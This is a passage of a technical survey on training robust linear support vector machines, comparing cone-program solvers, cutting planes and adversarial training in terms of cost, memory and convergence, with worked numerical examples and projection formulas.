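With n = 10,000 examples, the ordinary SVM has 20,000 linear constraints, and √ν is about 141. One shared cone raises ν to 20,002. If every example has its own cone, ν is 30,000 and √ν is about 173, so the bound on the number of iterations differs little among the three versions. Some solvers halve the barrier and count each cone as 1, which makes the difference even smaller. The bound is much worse for a semidefinite program, where each cone adds to ν in proportion to its number of entries. With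 d = 784 pixels, 10,000 separate cones would raise √ν to about 2,800.

Actual iteration counts are much lower. Lobo and colleagues observed between 5 and 50, almost regardless of problem size. In *Interior-point methods for large-scale cone programming*, Andersen, Dahl and colleagues trained an ordinary ten-class SVM on MNIST in 27 iterations with 10,000 images and 46 with 60,000. The iteration count grew by a factor of 1.7, while the square root of the number of images grew by a factor of 2.4.

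The bound depends only logarithmically on the accuracy. For the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls with an ‖w‖₁ penalty, training is a linear program, and the strongly polynomial algorithm that OpenAI released in November 2026 removes even the dependence on the number of digits in the data, though so far only in theory. Sophie Huiberts described the algorithm in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

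Modern solvers follow the central path for the original problem and its dual together. A typical iteration has five steps:

1. Compute a scaling for each constraint from the current primal and dual solutions.
2. Build the matrix of the Newton system and factor it into triangular matrices.
3. Solve the system for a direction that aims straight at the optimum, and find how far the solution could move before it hits the boundary.
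4. Solve again with the same factors for a corrected direction that stays closer to the central path.
5. Move along the corrected direction and stop if the gap between the primal and dual objectives is small enough.

Factoring the matrix and solving with the factors take most of the time. If P holds the quadratic part of the objective, G the coefficients of the constraints and W the scalings, the matrix is

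P + GᵀW⁻¹W⁻ᵀG.

A linear constraint contributes a multiple of the outer product of its row with itself, while a cone constraint ‖Sw‖₂ ≤ t contributes a multiple of SᵀS, plus a few outer products and a few entries for t.

### Operations and memory for three versions of the SVM

In the ordinary SVM, let aᵢ be the weight that the scaling gives to the margin constraint of example i, and cᵢ the weight of ξᵢ ≥ 0. Each ξᵢ appears only in its own two constraints, so the solver can eliminate it cheaply. What remains, apart from one row and column for b, is

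(I + Σ hᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ) Δw = r, with hᵢ = aᵢcᵢ/(aᵢ + cᵢ),

where Δw is the change in the weights and r is a known vector. The matrix has d rows and d columns however many examples there are. Building it takes about nd² multiplications and factoring it about d³/3 operations. For n = 10,000 and d = 784, these are 6.1 billion and 0.16 billion.

With one shared cone, each margin constraint gains one coefficient, −ρᵢ, and the matrix gains one row and column for t. The constraint ‖w‖₂ ≤ t has S = I, so it adds only a multiple of the identity and the outer products to the matrix. The extra work is about 2·n·d plus a few times d², or about 17 million operations, which is 0.3 percent of the total.

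Ellipsoids require more computation because SᵀS is no longer the identity. With k different ellipsoids distributed among n examples, building the matrix takes on the order of nd² + kd³ operations, according to Andersen and colleagues. If every example has its own ellipsoid, k = n and the second term is d times the first.

| | Ordinary SVM | One shared cone | One dense ellipsoid per example |
|---|---|---|---|
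| Linear constraints | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Second-order cones | 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Total entries in the constraints | 20,000 | 20,785 | 7.86 million |
| Operations to build the matrix | 6.1 billion | 6.2 billion | 4.8 trillion |
| Time for 30 iterations at 100 billion operations per second | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 24 minutes |
| Memory for the data | 63 MB | 63 MB | 49 GB |

The last figure is for 10,000 matrices of 784 × 784 numbers at 8 bytes each. Storing only one triangle of each matrix halves the total to about 25 GB, but the solver also needs memory for its own copies of the constraints and for the factors.

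A custom solver can avoid much of the arithmetic. For an ellipsoid, SᵢᵀSᵢ is κᵢ² times the covariance matrix Σᵢ, which does not change between iterations. A solver that stores these products only has to add n weighted matrices at each iteration, which reduces the work to the order of nd², but it must read all 49 GB each time. Simpler covariances save more. If the errors of different pixels are independent, each Σᵢ is diagonal and together they take up 63 MB. In the missing-data method of Shivaswamy and colleagues, only the missing features are uncertain, so 100 missing pixels per image would need 0.8 GB.

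The count also changes when there are more features than examples. With 1,000 examples and 100,000 features, the d × d matrix would take 80 GB. Andersen and colleagues describe a standard remedy, using the matrix inversion lemma to reduce the Newton system to an n × n one, whose matrix takes only 8 MB here. The ball-robust SVM can use this remedy because its cone adds only a multiple of the identity and a few outer products. The remedy generally doesn't work with a dense covariance matrix.

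### Reported training times

Andersen and colleagues trained a robust SVM on random data with 4,000 examples, 200 features and 50 different ellipsoids. The general-purpose solver SDPT3 took about 130 seconds, compared with 4.1 for an interior-point solver they had customized for the problem. Most of that difference comes from using a general-purpose solver rather than from robustness. In the customized solver, going from 2 to 100 different ellipsoids raised the training time from 2.5 to 5.0 seconds with 4,000 examples. With 16,000 examples, it rose only from 12.5 to 13.7 seconds, because the nd² term matters more.

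Woolnough and colleagues compared plain and robust SVMs in MOSEK on three datasets with 541 to 768 records. The plain SVM took 0.09 to 0.11 seconds and the ball-robust SVM took 1.13 to 2.33 seconds, or 13 to 21 times as long. Some of this difference may come from their formulation rather than from robustness itself, because it writes ‖w‖₂ into the constraint of every example instead of sharing one variable t. The robust model also had an extra ℓ1 penalty, which accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

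*A Robust Twin Parametric Margin Support Vector Machine for Multiclass Classification* uses the same norm in its robust and non-robust models. With ℓ2 balls, training in MOSEK took between 1.03 and 1.13 seconds, compared with 0.84 to 1.07 seconds without uncertainty. The increase on each dataset was between 2 and 25 percent. The largest of the three datasets had 374 records, so setting up the problem may have taken much of the time. The result agrees with the operation count, but a test on thousands of examples would be more informative.

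The larger slowdown comes from giving up software written for the ordinary SVM. Nguyen and colleagues trained their robust SVM in SCS, a general-purpose solver, because Python had no dedicated library for it like LinearSVC, a widely used routine for the linear SVM. Specialized solvers often update one dual multiplier αᵢ at a time, and each update takes on the order of d operations. In the example with 10,000 images, a pass over all the multipliers takes about 16 million operations, so one interior-point iteration takes as much arithmetic as nearly 400 passes.

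With the hinge loss and the same ℓ2 radius for every input, tuning C in an ordinary SVM keeps the speed of standard SVM solvers. Other cases require either algorithms built for the robust problem, such as screening and projected gradient methods, or a slower general-purpose solver.

### Solvers that avoid repeated factorization

MOSEK and Gurobi are the best-known commercial interior-point solvers for cone programs. Free ones include ECOS, a compact solver originally written for embedded devices, and Clarabel, a newer one included as a standard solver in CVXPY, a popular Python modelling package. *Clarabel* (2024) reports that the solver outperformed leading solvers on quadratic programs and large SOCPs. Clarabel also accepts quadratic objectives such as the SVM's ½‖w‖₂².

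All of these solvers factor a new matrix at every iteration. SCS does not. It uses operator splitting, which alternates between a linear system and a projection onto the cones. The matrix of the linear system stays fixed, so one factorization can serve many iterations. The projection is also cheap. To project (u, t) onto the cone ‖u‖₂ ≤ t, SCS leaves the point alone if it is already inside and moves it to the origin if ‖u‖₂ ≤ −t. In all other cases the nearest point of the cone is

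½(‖u‖₂ + t) · (u/‖u‖₂, 1).

For example, (3, 4, 3) lies outside the cone because 5 is greater than 3, and its projection is (2.4, 3.2, 4).

After the factorization, each SCS iteration on the shared-cone SVM takes roughly 2·n·d + d² operations, or 16 million in the example. Thirty interior-point iterations therefore take as much arithmetic as about 11,000 SCS iterations. Which solver finishes sooner depends on the accuracy required, because the number of iterations a first-order method such as SCS needs can grow quickly with each extra digit.

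*GPU-Accelerated Conic Quadratic Programming with Local Linear Convergence under Strict Complementarity* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports iteration counts for PDHCG-CQP, a first-order solver that runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and needs no factorization. On a set of problems with quadratic constraints, the solver needed about 26,000 iterations for a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, 310,000 for 10⁻⁶ and 687,000 for 10⁻⁸, and the running time rose from 4.7 to 82 seconds.

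In the same experiment, when the researchers converted the quadratic objective into a cone constraint, the solver needed about three times as many iterations and three times as long. The robust SVM should also gain from keeping ½‖w‖₂² in the objective. It is a sum of squares, one for each weight, and for such separable objectives PDHCG-CQP can replace an inner loop of gradient steps with a single projection.

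Li and colleagues also tested 18 public SOCPs on an H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. Their solver and another first-order solver, HPR-SOCP, solved all 18 at tolerances of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁴, their solver took 18.8 seconds on average and HPR-SOCP took 18.1. PDCS, a similar first-order GPU solver, was much slower in their conic tests, and solvers that use factorization beat it even on large problems.

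GPUs can speed up interior-point methods too. Chen, Tse and colleagues (2024) moved Clarabel to a GPU in *CuClarabel*. On quadratic programs from portfolio selection and robust regression, with problem sizes from 5,000 to 25,000, the GPU version was more than twice as fast as Gurobi, about four times as fast as MOSEK and ten times as fast as Clarabel on a CPU. They also tested 120 SOCPs that model power flow in electricity networks, each with more than 2,000 cones. Within an hour, the GPU version solved 118 of them and the CPU version 104. MOSEK failed on about 40 percent, even after a preliminary step that simplifies the problem.

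The power-flow results are weak evidence about robust classifiers because the power-flow cones have only three or four entries each, whereas the shared cone for a 784-pixel image has 785. Chen and colleagues normally assign each cone to one GPU thread. This works well for thousands of tiny cones but badly for a few large ones, so they added a routine that divides large cones among many threads. The shared-cone SVM has only one cone and many dense linear constraints, so the quadratic programs are a closer comparison.

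High precision reduces the advantage of GPUs. *GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers* (2025) reports a speed-up of about four on its 28 largest linear programs at medium precision. At high precision the gain was smaller, and the GPU solver completed significantly fewer problems.

Training a classifier rarely requires high precision. A solver that stops early may return a slightly worse classifier, but the formula for that classifier's robust margins is still exact. A reasonable starting tolerance is usually 10⁻⁴, and a tolerance this loose favours first-order methods on large problems.

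Faster processors do not reduce the memory that separate dense ellipsoids need. Chen and colleagues used a GPU with 24 GB, about half of what the covariance matrices in the example need. The H100 could hold them, but a sparse-matrix format that stores a four-byte index with every number would bring the total to about 74 GB and leave little memory free.

### Cutting planes

A cutting-plane method replaces the cone constraints with linear constraints that it adds as needed. It solves an ordinary SVM, finds the worst perturbation of each example for the resulting weights, and adds a linear constraint for every perturbed example that violates the margin constraint. It solves the enlarged problem and repeats these steps until no perturbation violates its constraint by more than a small tolerance.

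The points x₁ = (1/2, 1/4) and x₂ = (1/2, 1/2) from the previous section both have label +1. With no offset and an ℓ2 ball of radius 1/4 around x₂ only, the exact robust solution is about (1.55, 1.55).

| Constraints added | Weights | Robust margin of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.60, 0.80) | 0.75 |
| 1 | (1.22, 1.71) | 0.94 |
| 2 | (1.64, 1.41) | 0.98 |

The robust margin must be at least 1. Each added constraint is exact for one direction of w and too loose for the others, so the weights overshoot and then move back. If both points have perturbation balls of radius 1/4, one constraint on the shared variable t is enough, because the robust and ordinary solutions point in the same direction.

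When all the examples share the same perturbation ball, the method needs only one new constraint per round, u·w ≤ t, which applies to every example. Here u is the unit vector in the current direction of w. For an ℓ∞ ball, u is instead a vector of signs. There are finitely many sign vectors, so the method must eventually stop with an exact answer, although 2⁷⁸⁴ is too large to be a useful bound on the number of rounds. An ℓ2 ball has no such bound, and approximating it well in high dimensions may take many linear constraints.

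Cutting planes have a clear advantage in memory when every example has its own ellipsoid. The worst point for example i is

xᵢ − yᵢκᵢΣᵢw/‖Σᵢ^(1/2)w‖₂,

so a program can read one covariance matrix from disk, compute this point and discard the matrix. If all 10,000 images needed a new constraint in each of 20 rounds, the added constraints would take up about 1.25 GB instead of 49. Each round still has to read every matrix and solve a larger quadratic program than the last.

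Bertsimas, Dunning and Lubin (2016) compared the two approaches in *Reformulation versus cutting-planes for robust optimization*. For uncertainty sets with flat sides, neither was consistently faster. For ellipsoids, reformulation as a cone program was better on linear problems, but neither was consistently better when some variables had to be whole numbers. Running both in parallel and stopping at the first answer reduced the time to 50 to 75 percent of what either needed alone. The robust SVM has no whole-number variables, so the cone program is the better default for balls or ellipsoids if it fits in memory.

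Adversarial training discards the old perturbations after each update, whereas a cutting-plane method keeps them as constraints and solves the enlarged problem to optimality before searching for new ones.

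## Does adversarial training by gradient attacks reach the same linear classifier?

For a linear classifier with two classes, adversarial training minimizes the same objective as the robust programs in earlier sections, because a single attack step finds the exact worst perturbation. If the minimizer is unique, both approaches reach it. On separable data, no finite weights minimize the logistic loss, so we instead compare the direction in which the weights grow with the direction of the robust SVM's weights.

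### One attack step is exact

Let h be the loss as a function of the margin m = y(w·x + b). The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is h′(m)·y·w. For the logistic loss, h′(m) is always negative, so this gradient is a positive multiple of −yw at every point of the ball. FGSM therefore moves the input by −yρ·sign(w), and a normalized gradient step for an ℓ2 ball moves it by −yρw/‖w‖₂. These are the worst-case perturbations given by the dual-norm argument, so one step solves the inner maximization exactly in both cases.

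Further PGD steps leave the perturbation unchanged. For ℓ∞, another step pushes each coordinate farther past its limit, and clipping returns it to the same place. For ℓ2, another step lengthens the perturbation without turning it, and the projection restores its length. If the step size α is smaller than ρ, PGD started at x needs ρ/α steps (rounded up) to reach the same point. A random start in an ℓ2 ball makes the attack slightly weaker, because PGD then approaches the worst point without reaching it. Near that point, each step multiplies the remaining error perpendicular to the gradient by about ρ/(ρ + α), which is 0.8 when α is a quarter of ρ. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the stronger attacks developed for deep learning offer no improvement over FGSM on linear models.

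There are two exceptions. The first is the hinge loss, which is flat above a margin of 1, so its gradient there is zero and FGSM does not move the input. With a margin of 1.2 and ρ‖w‖∗ = 0.5, the true worst-case loss is 0.3, but the loss after the attack is 0. Attacking the margin instead of the loss fixes this. The second is an ℓ2 ball combined with limits on pixel values. For the earlier example with w = (−3, 4), b = 2 and the input (1, 0.5), one normalized step of size 0.2 followed by clipping gives (1, 0.34) and a margin of 0.36. The true robust margin is 0.2, and here PGD needs several steps to find it.

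### The same function to minimize

With an exact attack, adversarial training minimizes

(1/n) Σ h(yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ρ‖w‖∗) + penalty,

which is the convex function that the robust program minimizes. The two penalties must match. If the program uses ½‖w‖₂² + C Σ ξᵢ, a training loop that averages the loss over n examples needs the penalty ‖w‖₂²/(2nC). Mixing original and perturbed inputs in equal parts, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, gives a different convex function and in general a different classifier.

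The training step computes the correct gradient even though it treats the perturbation as fixed, when the worst perturbation actually depends on w. For an ℓ2 ball, the gradient at the perturbed input is h′(M)·(yx − ρw/‖w‖₂), where M is the robust margin. Differentiating h(y(w·x + b) − ρ‖w‖₂) directly gives the same vector. Danskin's theorem covers the other norms. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* used it to show that adversarial training is subgradient descent on the robust loss. A subgradient is the slope of any plane that touches the graph of a convex function at a point and lies nowhere above it, so it exists even where the function has a kink.

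The penalty ½‖w‖₂² makes the optimal w unique, so adversarial training with the hinge loss approaches the weights of the robust SVM if its step sizes shrink suitably and the attack targets the margin. Any remaining difference comes from stopping training early.

### Kinks in the norm

The term ρ‖w‖∗ makes gradient descent difficult because it has kinks. The ℓ2 norm has a kink only at w = 0, but the ℓ1 norm, which appears when the perturbations are in an ℓ∞ ball, has one wherever any weight is zero. Solutions with the ℓ1 norm often lie on these kinks because features smaller than ρ usually get zero weight.

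Consider an SVM with one weight, no offset, C = 1 and a single example with x = 0.1 and label +1. With a radius of 0.25, the objective is

½w² + max(0, 1 − 0.1w + 0.25|w|),

and the best weight is 0. Near zero, the slope is about 0.15 on the positive side and −0.35 on the negative side, so it doesn't fade as w approaches the solution. Subgradient descent with a step size of 0.1 eventually cycles through about 0.035, 0.016 and −0.001. A step size of 0.01 makes the swings about ten times smaller but also slows progress everywhere else.

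For convex functions with kinks, the standard guarantee is an error of order 1/√k after k steps, compared with 1/k for smooth ones. Ribeiro and colleagues give the 1/√k rate for FGSM combined with gradient descent. Smooth reformulations of the problem can avoid this slower rate.

For ℓ2 balls and logistic loss, gradient descent does better than this guarantee. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* proved that the robust loss falls at a rate of (ln t)²/t after t steps if the step size is small enough and ρ is below the largest achievable margin. The robust loss is not differentiable at the origin, but it is smooth everywhere else, and after the first step the weights stay at least a fixed distance from the origin.

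### Weights that grow forever

If a classifier has positive robust margins on all the training examples, multiplying w and b by 10 multiplies those margins by 10. Raising a robust margin from 1 to 10 lowers its logistic loss from 0.31 to 0.000045. Scaling w and b up further always lowers the loss, so without a penalty no finite weights minimize it. A convex solver then has no optimum to return, and gradient descent keeps increasing the norm of the weights.

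Li and colleagues studied the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins. They showed that there is no finite minimizer if ρ is below the largest radius at which a linear classifier can still label every ball correctly. Above that radius there is exactly one, so gradient descent and a convex solver again have the same target.

When the weights grow without limit, their direction determines the classifier. An example with a robust margin of 20 contributes e⁴, or about 55, times as much to the gradient as one with a margin of 24. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest robust margins dominate the gradient, and the weight vector becomes a combination of those examples under their worst-case perturbations. The robust SVM's solution has the same form, which suggests that the two directions should agree in the limit.

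This robust SVM uses the penalty ½‖w‖₂² because gradient descent steps are measured in the Euclidean norm. Other algorithms can lead to other directions of w. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) studied steepest descent under different norms and found that a mismatch between the algorithm and the perturbations can make the classifier less robust on new data. In its experiments, the choice of algorithm mattered more as the perturbations grew.

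### Early results on speed and direction

A classifier can be robust on the training set long before its direction converges. If the average robust logistic loss over n training examples is at most (ln 2)/n, no single example has a loss above ln 2, so no robust margin is negative. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* used this fact to show that adversarial training with ℓ2 perturbations reaches a margin of ρ in a polynomial number of steps. Here, "margin" means the distance from the boundary to the nearest training input.

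Ordinary gradient descent can take exponentially longer than adversarial training from a bad starting point. Take a single example, (1, 0) with label +1, and starting weights (0, 10). Ordinary training never changes the second weight, because the second feature is zero, so the boundary turns only as the first weight grows, roughly like ln t after t steps. With a step size of 1, the input is 0.9 from the boundary after about 900 million steps. Adversarial training with ρ = 0.9 reaches that distance in 13 steps, because the norm term also shrinks the second weight. These starting weights favor adversarial training, since ordinary descent from zero weights would reach the best direction in one step.

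The same paper gave a short proof for a robust version of the perceptron, an old algorithm that updates the weights only when it meets a misclassified example. The robust version updates whenever an example's robust margin is zero or less. Let the inputs have length at most 1 and let γ be the largest achievable margin. Each update moves w by at least γ − ρ along the best direction and adds at most (1 + ρ)² to its squared length. After k updates from zero, therefore,

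k(γ − ρ) ≤ ‖w‖₂ ≤ √k(1 + ρ),

so k is at most ((1 + ρ)/(γ − ρ))². For γ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.25, the limit is 25 updates. The algorithm then stops at a classifier with a margin of at least ρ, but not necessarily at the one with the largest margin.

Training can be slow even if it keeps every old perturbation. The paper also analysed a procedure that stores every perturbed input and accepts any boundary that separates the stored points. In the worst case, the margin stays small for a number of rounds exponential in the dimension. This bound doesn't apply to the cutting-plane method of the previous section, which chooses the shortest weight vector that satisfies its constraints rather than an arbitrary separator.

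Li and colleagues found that, for ℓ2 perturbations, adversarial training can approach the ordinary SVM's direction much faster than ordinary training, with a directional error of about 1/√T after T steps instead of 1/ln T. This rate requires ρ to be just below γ, and closer for larger T. The robust margins then stay small, the gradients stay large and the weights keep growing. In practice γ is unknown before training, and an ordinary SVM solver finds the same direction without using γ.

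For perturbations in other norms, they proved that the direction of the trained classifier's weights converges to that of the robust SVM's weights, the robust max-margin direction. The proven rate for the distance between the two directions was only 1/√(ln t), and the permitted step size shrank exponentially with √d, making it far smaller than the step sizes used in practice.

### Any constant step size

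Feng and Paudice removed the limit on the step size for logistic loss and ℓ∞ perturbations. They proved that if some linear classifier labels every ball correctly, gradient descent with any constant step size approaches the robust max-margin direction. After t steps, the distance between the classifier's direction and the robust max-margin direction is at most of order ln ln t/ln t.

The first part of the proof shows how fast the weights grow in the right direction. Assume for simplicity that every label is +1 and that there is no offset. Let u be the robust max-margin direction, with length 1, and let γ_ρ be the smallest robust margin that u achieves. A training step is

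w ← w + η Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − ρs), with λᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(Mᵢ)),

where s contains the signs of the weights and Mᵢ is the robust margin of example i. Let v = w·u be the progress along u.

1. Every vector xᵢ − ρs lies in the ball around xᵢ, so its inner product with u is at least γ_ρ. A step therefore increases v by at least ηγ_ρ Σ λᵢ.
2. At least one example has a robust margin of at most γ_ρv, because no sideways component of w can improve all the margins that limit u. For that example, λᵢ is at least ½e^(−γ_ρv).
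3. Together, these facts imply that e^(γ_ρv) rises by at least ηγ_ρ²/2 per step.

Starting from zero weights, this gives

v ≥ (1/γ_ρ) ln(1 + ηγ_ρ²t/2).

The rest of the proof compares the weights w with a reference point that moves along u, and uses convexity to bound the part of w perpendicular to u by a multiple of ln ln t. Dividing this bound by v gives the rate.

The rate is tight. On the two points x₁ and x₂ from the section on regularization, with ℓ∞ balls of radius 1/4, the weights grow like 4 ln t and 4 ln ln t, whereas the robust SVM's second weight is zero. The ratio ln ln t/ln t is 0.28 after a thousand steps, 0.19 after a million and 0.15 after a billion, so training longer is a poor way to get an accurate direction.

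The effect on robustness is smaller than one might expect from these numbers. After one step on this dataset, the classifier already withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.39, compared with 0.5 for the limit direction.

### A dataset that defeats every constant step size

Convergence on every dataset doesn't imply a useful bound that holds for all of them. Feng and Paudice proved that for any ℓ∞ radius ρ between 0 and 2 and any budget of T steps with T > 64/ρ, there is a dataset on which gradient descent still has a substantial loss at step T, whatever constant step size it uses. The dataset has one example with label +1:

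x = (2, 1/q, …, 1/q), with q = 4T² and q² small features.

The robust SVM for this example has an easy solution by hand. It minimizes ½‖w‖₂² subject to w·x − ρ‖w‖₁ ≥ 1. A weight wⱼ on a small feature changes the left side by wⱼ/q − ρ|wⱼ|. This is negative for any nonzero wⱼ, because 1/q is far below ρ. All the small weights should therefore be zero, which leaves (2 − ρ)w₁ ≥ 1, and the solution is

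w = (1/(2 − ρ), 0, …, 0).

For ρ = 1, this is (1, 0, …, 0), with a robust margin of exactly 1.

Gradient descent goes wrong at its first step. The attack depends on the signs of the weights, which start at zero, so it doesn't change the input, and the first step gives every small feature a small positive weight. At the second step, the attack moves each small feature by ρ, far more than its value of 1/q, and descent pushes the weights on these features well below zero. Because their signs have flipped, the attack reverses direction, and the third step pushes the weights back up.

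For ρ = 1, the smallest permitted budget is T = 65, which gives q = 16,900 and about 286 million small features. With a step size of 1, training proceeds as follows.

| Steps taken | First weight | Each small weight | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00003 | 8,400 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.9999 | 286 million |
| 3 | 3 | 0.00015 | 42,000 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.9998 | 286 million |
| 65 | 65 | 0.0038 | 1.09 million |

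Even the positive weights each lower the robust margin, and because there are 286 million of them, the total reduction is large. After 65 steps, the classifier still labels the original input correctly but misclassifies it under attack.

The proof for a general step size has two cases. Let A = ln(8ρqT), which is about 16 in this example.

If η is at least 16A/(ρq), the small weights keep alternating between values that are never close enough to zero. By step T they lower the robust margin by at least ηρT²/2, while the first weight raises it by at most 4ηT. Because ρT is greater than 64, the decrease is more than eight times the increase, and the robust margin is negative enough that the logistic loss is at least A.

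If η is smaller than 16A/(ρq), the small weights still can't raise the robust margin, and the first weight doesn't have time to grow. The robust margin stays below ln(192/ρ), so the loss is above ln(1 + ρ/192).

This constant is about 0.005 for ρ = 1, but it is a cautious bound that covers all permitted budgets. At T = 65, the two cases are separated by a step size of about 0.015. With smaller steps, the first weight is at most 0.98 after 65 steps, so the loss is at least 0.31, compared with 0.69 at the start. With larger steps, the loss is at least 16.

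On the same dataset, the loss also increases infinitely often, even though it tends to zero. When the small weights go from positive to negative and back, they can end slightly farther from zero than they began. Late in training, two such steps change the robust margin by approximately 2ηλ((2 − ρ)² − (ρq − 1)), where λ is the example's current weight in the gradient. This change is negative because ρq is so large. For ordinary logistic regression, by contrast, Feng and Paudice cite a 2024 theorem of Wu and colleagues that the loss decreases steadily after some finite time and that a step size proportional to T can achieve a loss of order 1/T², up to logarithmic factors.

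### How far the lower bound reaches

The dataset changes with the budget T. For T = 65 it has 286 million features, and it still needs at least 19 million as the radius approaches 2. On any fixed dataset, the robust loss still falls at a rate of about 1/t, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that is independent of dimension, but it doesn't imply that training will fail on 784-pixel images. A general-purpose solver would also have trouble storing 286 million weights, so being able to solve the problem easily by hand isn't evidence that cone programming software would do better in practice.

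The theorem also covers only deterministic gradient descent with a constant step size, so it doesn't apply to step sizes that shrink over time, momentum, or separate step sizes for each weight. Choosing training examples at random would make no difference here, since there is only one.

The result also depends on how the attack breaks ties. When a weight is zero, every movement of its feature has the same effect on the loss, and Feng and Paudice follow the usual software convention of not moving it. An equally valid attack for ρ = 1 at the starting point would move each small feature to zero and the first feature from 2 to 1. If the attack kept cancelling the small features, their weights would stay at zero, and a single step of size 20 would give a first weight of 10 and a loss of 0.000045. This remedy works because training starts exactly at zero, and the oscillation can return from other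 starting points.

### Faster convergence to the robust margin

With a constant step size, progress slows because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Dividing each step by the current loss prevents this, so the weights can grow in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its logarithm. *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) analysed such normalized steps for adversarial training with the exponential loss.

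Progress is measured by the gap between the classifier's margin and the largest possible margin, each divided by a mixture of ‖w‖₂ and the dual norm. With this normalization, the robust max-margin direction has the largest margin. The proof treats training as a game in which one player chooses the weights, another decides how much each example counts, and n more players choose the perturbations.

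| Perturbation norm | Normalized gradient descent | Accelerated method |
|---|---|---|
| ℓₛ with 1 < s ≤ 2 | (ln n)/T | (ln n)/T² |
| ℓₛ with 2 < s < ∞ | – | (ln n)/T |

The accelerated method adds Nesterov-style momentum, which uses earlier steps to speed up later ones. For 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps, the two rates in the first row are about 0.007 and 0.000007, ignoring data-dependent constants. The error in the direction is typically larger, on the order of the square root of the margin gap. These rates match the best ones for ordinary training on separable data, so perturbations in these norms need not slow convergence.

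The results cover ℓ2 perturbations but not ℓ1 or ℓ∞, and Feng and Paudice note that the analysis does not extend to ℓ∞. An ℓₛ norm with a large finite s could substitute for ℓ∞, since for 784 pixels the ℓ₁₀₀₀ norm is at most 0.7 percent larger. Li and colleagues trained on four points in the plane for 500,000 steps and got similar results with ℓ₁₀₀₀ and ℓ∞ perturbations. However, they used ordinary constant steps, so their experiment does not show whether the accelerated method would remain fast at such a large s.

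## Can algorithms built for the robust problem cut the cost?

General-purpose solvers don't use two properties of the robust problem that can save a great deal of computation. First, when the uncertainty sets are balls in the same norm, all the examples share one norm of w, so a gradient method can handle that norm in a single fast operation. Second, with the hinge loss, most examples don't affect the final classifier, so an algorithm can discard them before training ends.

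### Moving the norm into a constraint

Robust logistic regression is hard for gradient descent because the term ρ‖w‖∗ has kinks. Ribeiro and colleagues remove the norm from the loss with an extra variable t, as in the cone program, and solve

minimize (1/n) Σ h(yᵢw·xᵢ − at) subject to ρ‖w‖∗ ≤ at,

where h is the logistic loss and a is a positive constant. Setting a = ρ gives the familiar constraint ‖w‖∗ ≤ t. As before, the extra variable does not change the optimal weights. The model has no offset b, but adding one is easy because the constraint does not involve it.

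The new objective is smooth, with a curvature that is easy to bound. If (w, t) moves in the direction (u, s), the margin inside h changes at the rate yᵢu·xᵢ − as, whose square is at most 2(u·xᵢ)² + 2a²s². The second derivative of h never exceeds 1/4. The curvature in any direction is therefore at most

L = ½ max(Λ, a²),

where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. If a² is at most Λ, then L = Λ/2 whatever the radius.

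Projected gradient descent then repeatedly takes a gradient step of size 1/L and moves the result to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. PGD attacks use the same projection, but apply it to the input instead of the weights.

### Projecting onto the cone

Take a = ρ and ℓ2 perturbations, so that the constraint is ‖w‖₂ ≤ t, and let (u, s) be the point to project. Among all vectors w of length r, the closest to u points in the same direction as u and lies at a distance of |r − ‖u‖₂| from it. The remaining problem has only two unknowns:

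minimize (r − ‖u‖₂)² + (t − s)² subject to t ≥ r ≥ 0.

The solution is the formula that SCS uses. A point already in the cone stays where it is. For a point outside the cone with ‖u‖₂ + s > 0, the projection is w = ru/‖u‖₂ and t = r, where setting the derivative of the squared distance (r − ‖u‖₂)² + (r − s)² to zero gives r = ½(‖u‖₂ + s). If ‖u‖₂ + s ≤ 0, no positive r minimizes this distance, so the projection is the apex, w = 0 and t = 0.

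For example, (3, 4, −3) projects to (0.6, 0.8, 1), while (3, 4, −6) projects to the apex. For other values of a, the length is r = a(a‖u‖₂ + ρs)/(a² + ρ²), with t = ρr/a, and the projection is the apex when a‖u‖₂ + ρs ≤ 0. Ribeiro and colleagues' formula omits the apex case. For (3, 4, −6) it would return a point with t = −0.5, which is outside the cone. An implementation needs to check for this case because every gradient step lowers t and can push it well below zero when the weights are small.

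Projection to the apex also lets the method handle a kink. In the one-weight example from the previous section (x = 0.1, label +1, radius 0.25), now with the logistic loss, the best weight is again 0. The method starts from w = t = 0.05 with a step size of 1. The first gradient step leads to about (0.100, −0.075), which projects to (0.012, 0.012). The second leads to (0.062, −0.113), which projects to the apex. The weight then stays at exactly 0, whereas subgradient descent with the same step size never settles.

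For ℓ∞ perturbations, the constraint is ‖w‖₁ ≤ t. The projection of a point outside this cone moves every weight toward zero by the same amount λ, stopping at zero, and raises t by λ:

wⱼ = sign(uⱼ) max(|uⱼ| − λ, 0) and t = s + λ.

The right λ satisfies Σ max(|uⱼ| − λ, 0) = s + λ. This equation has exactly one solution because the right side increases with λ and the left side never does. For u = (4, −2, 0.5) and s = 3, the solution is λ = 1, and the projection is w = (3, −1, 0) with t = 4. Small weights become exactly zero, as they often are in the solution to the robust problem. The equation also gives the apex whenever no |uⱼ| exceeds −s.

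The ℓ2 projection takes about 2d multiplications. For the ℓ1 cone, Ribeiro and colleagues find λ by sorting the weights, which takes on the order of d log d operations. *Fast Epigraphical Projection-based Incremental Algorithms for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Support Vector Machine* (Li, Chen and So, 2020) uses a quick-select algorithm instead of sorting, which takes time proportional to d. The paper also uses this routine to compute the projection for ℓ1 perturbations, where the constraint is ‖w‖∞ ≤ t, by projecting (−u, −s) onto the ℓ1 cone and adding the result to (u, s).

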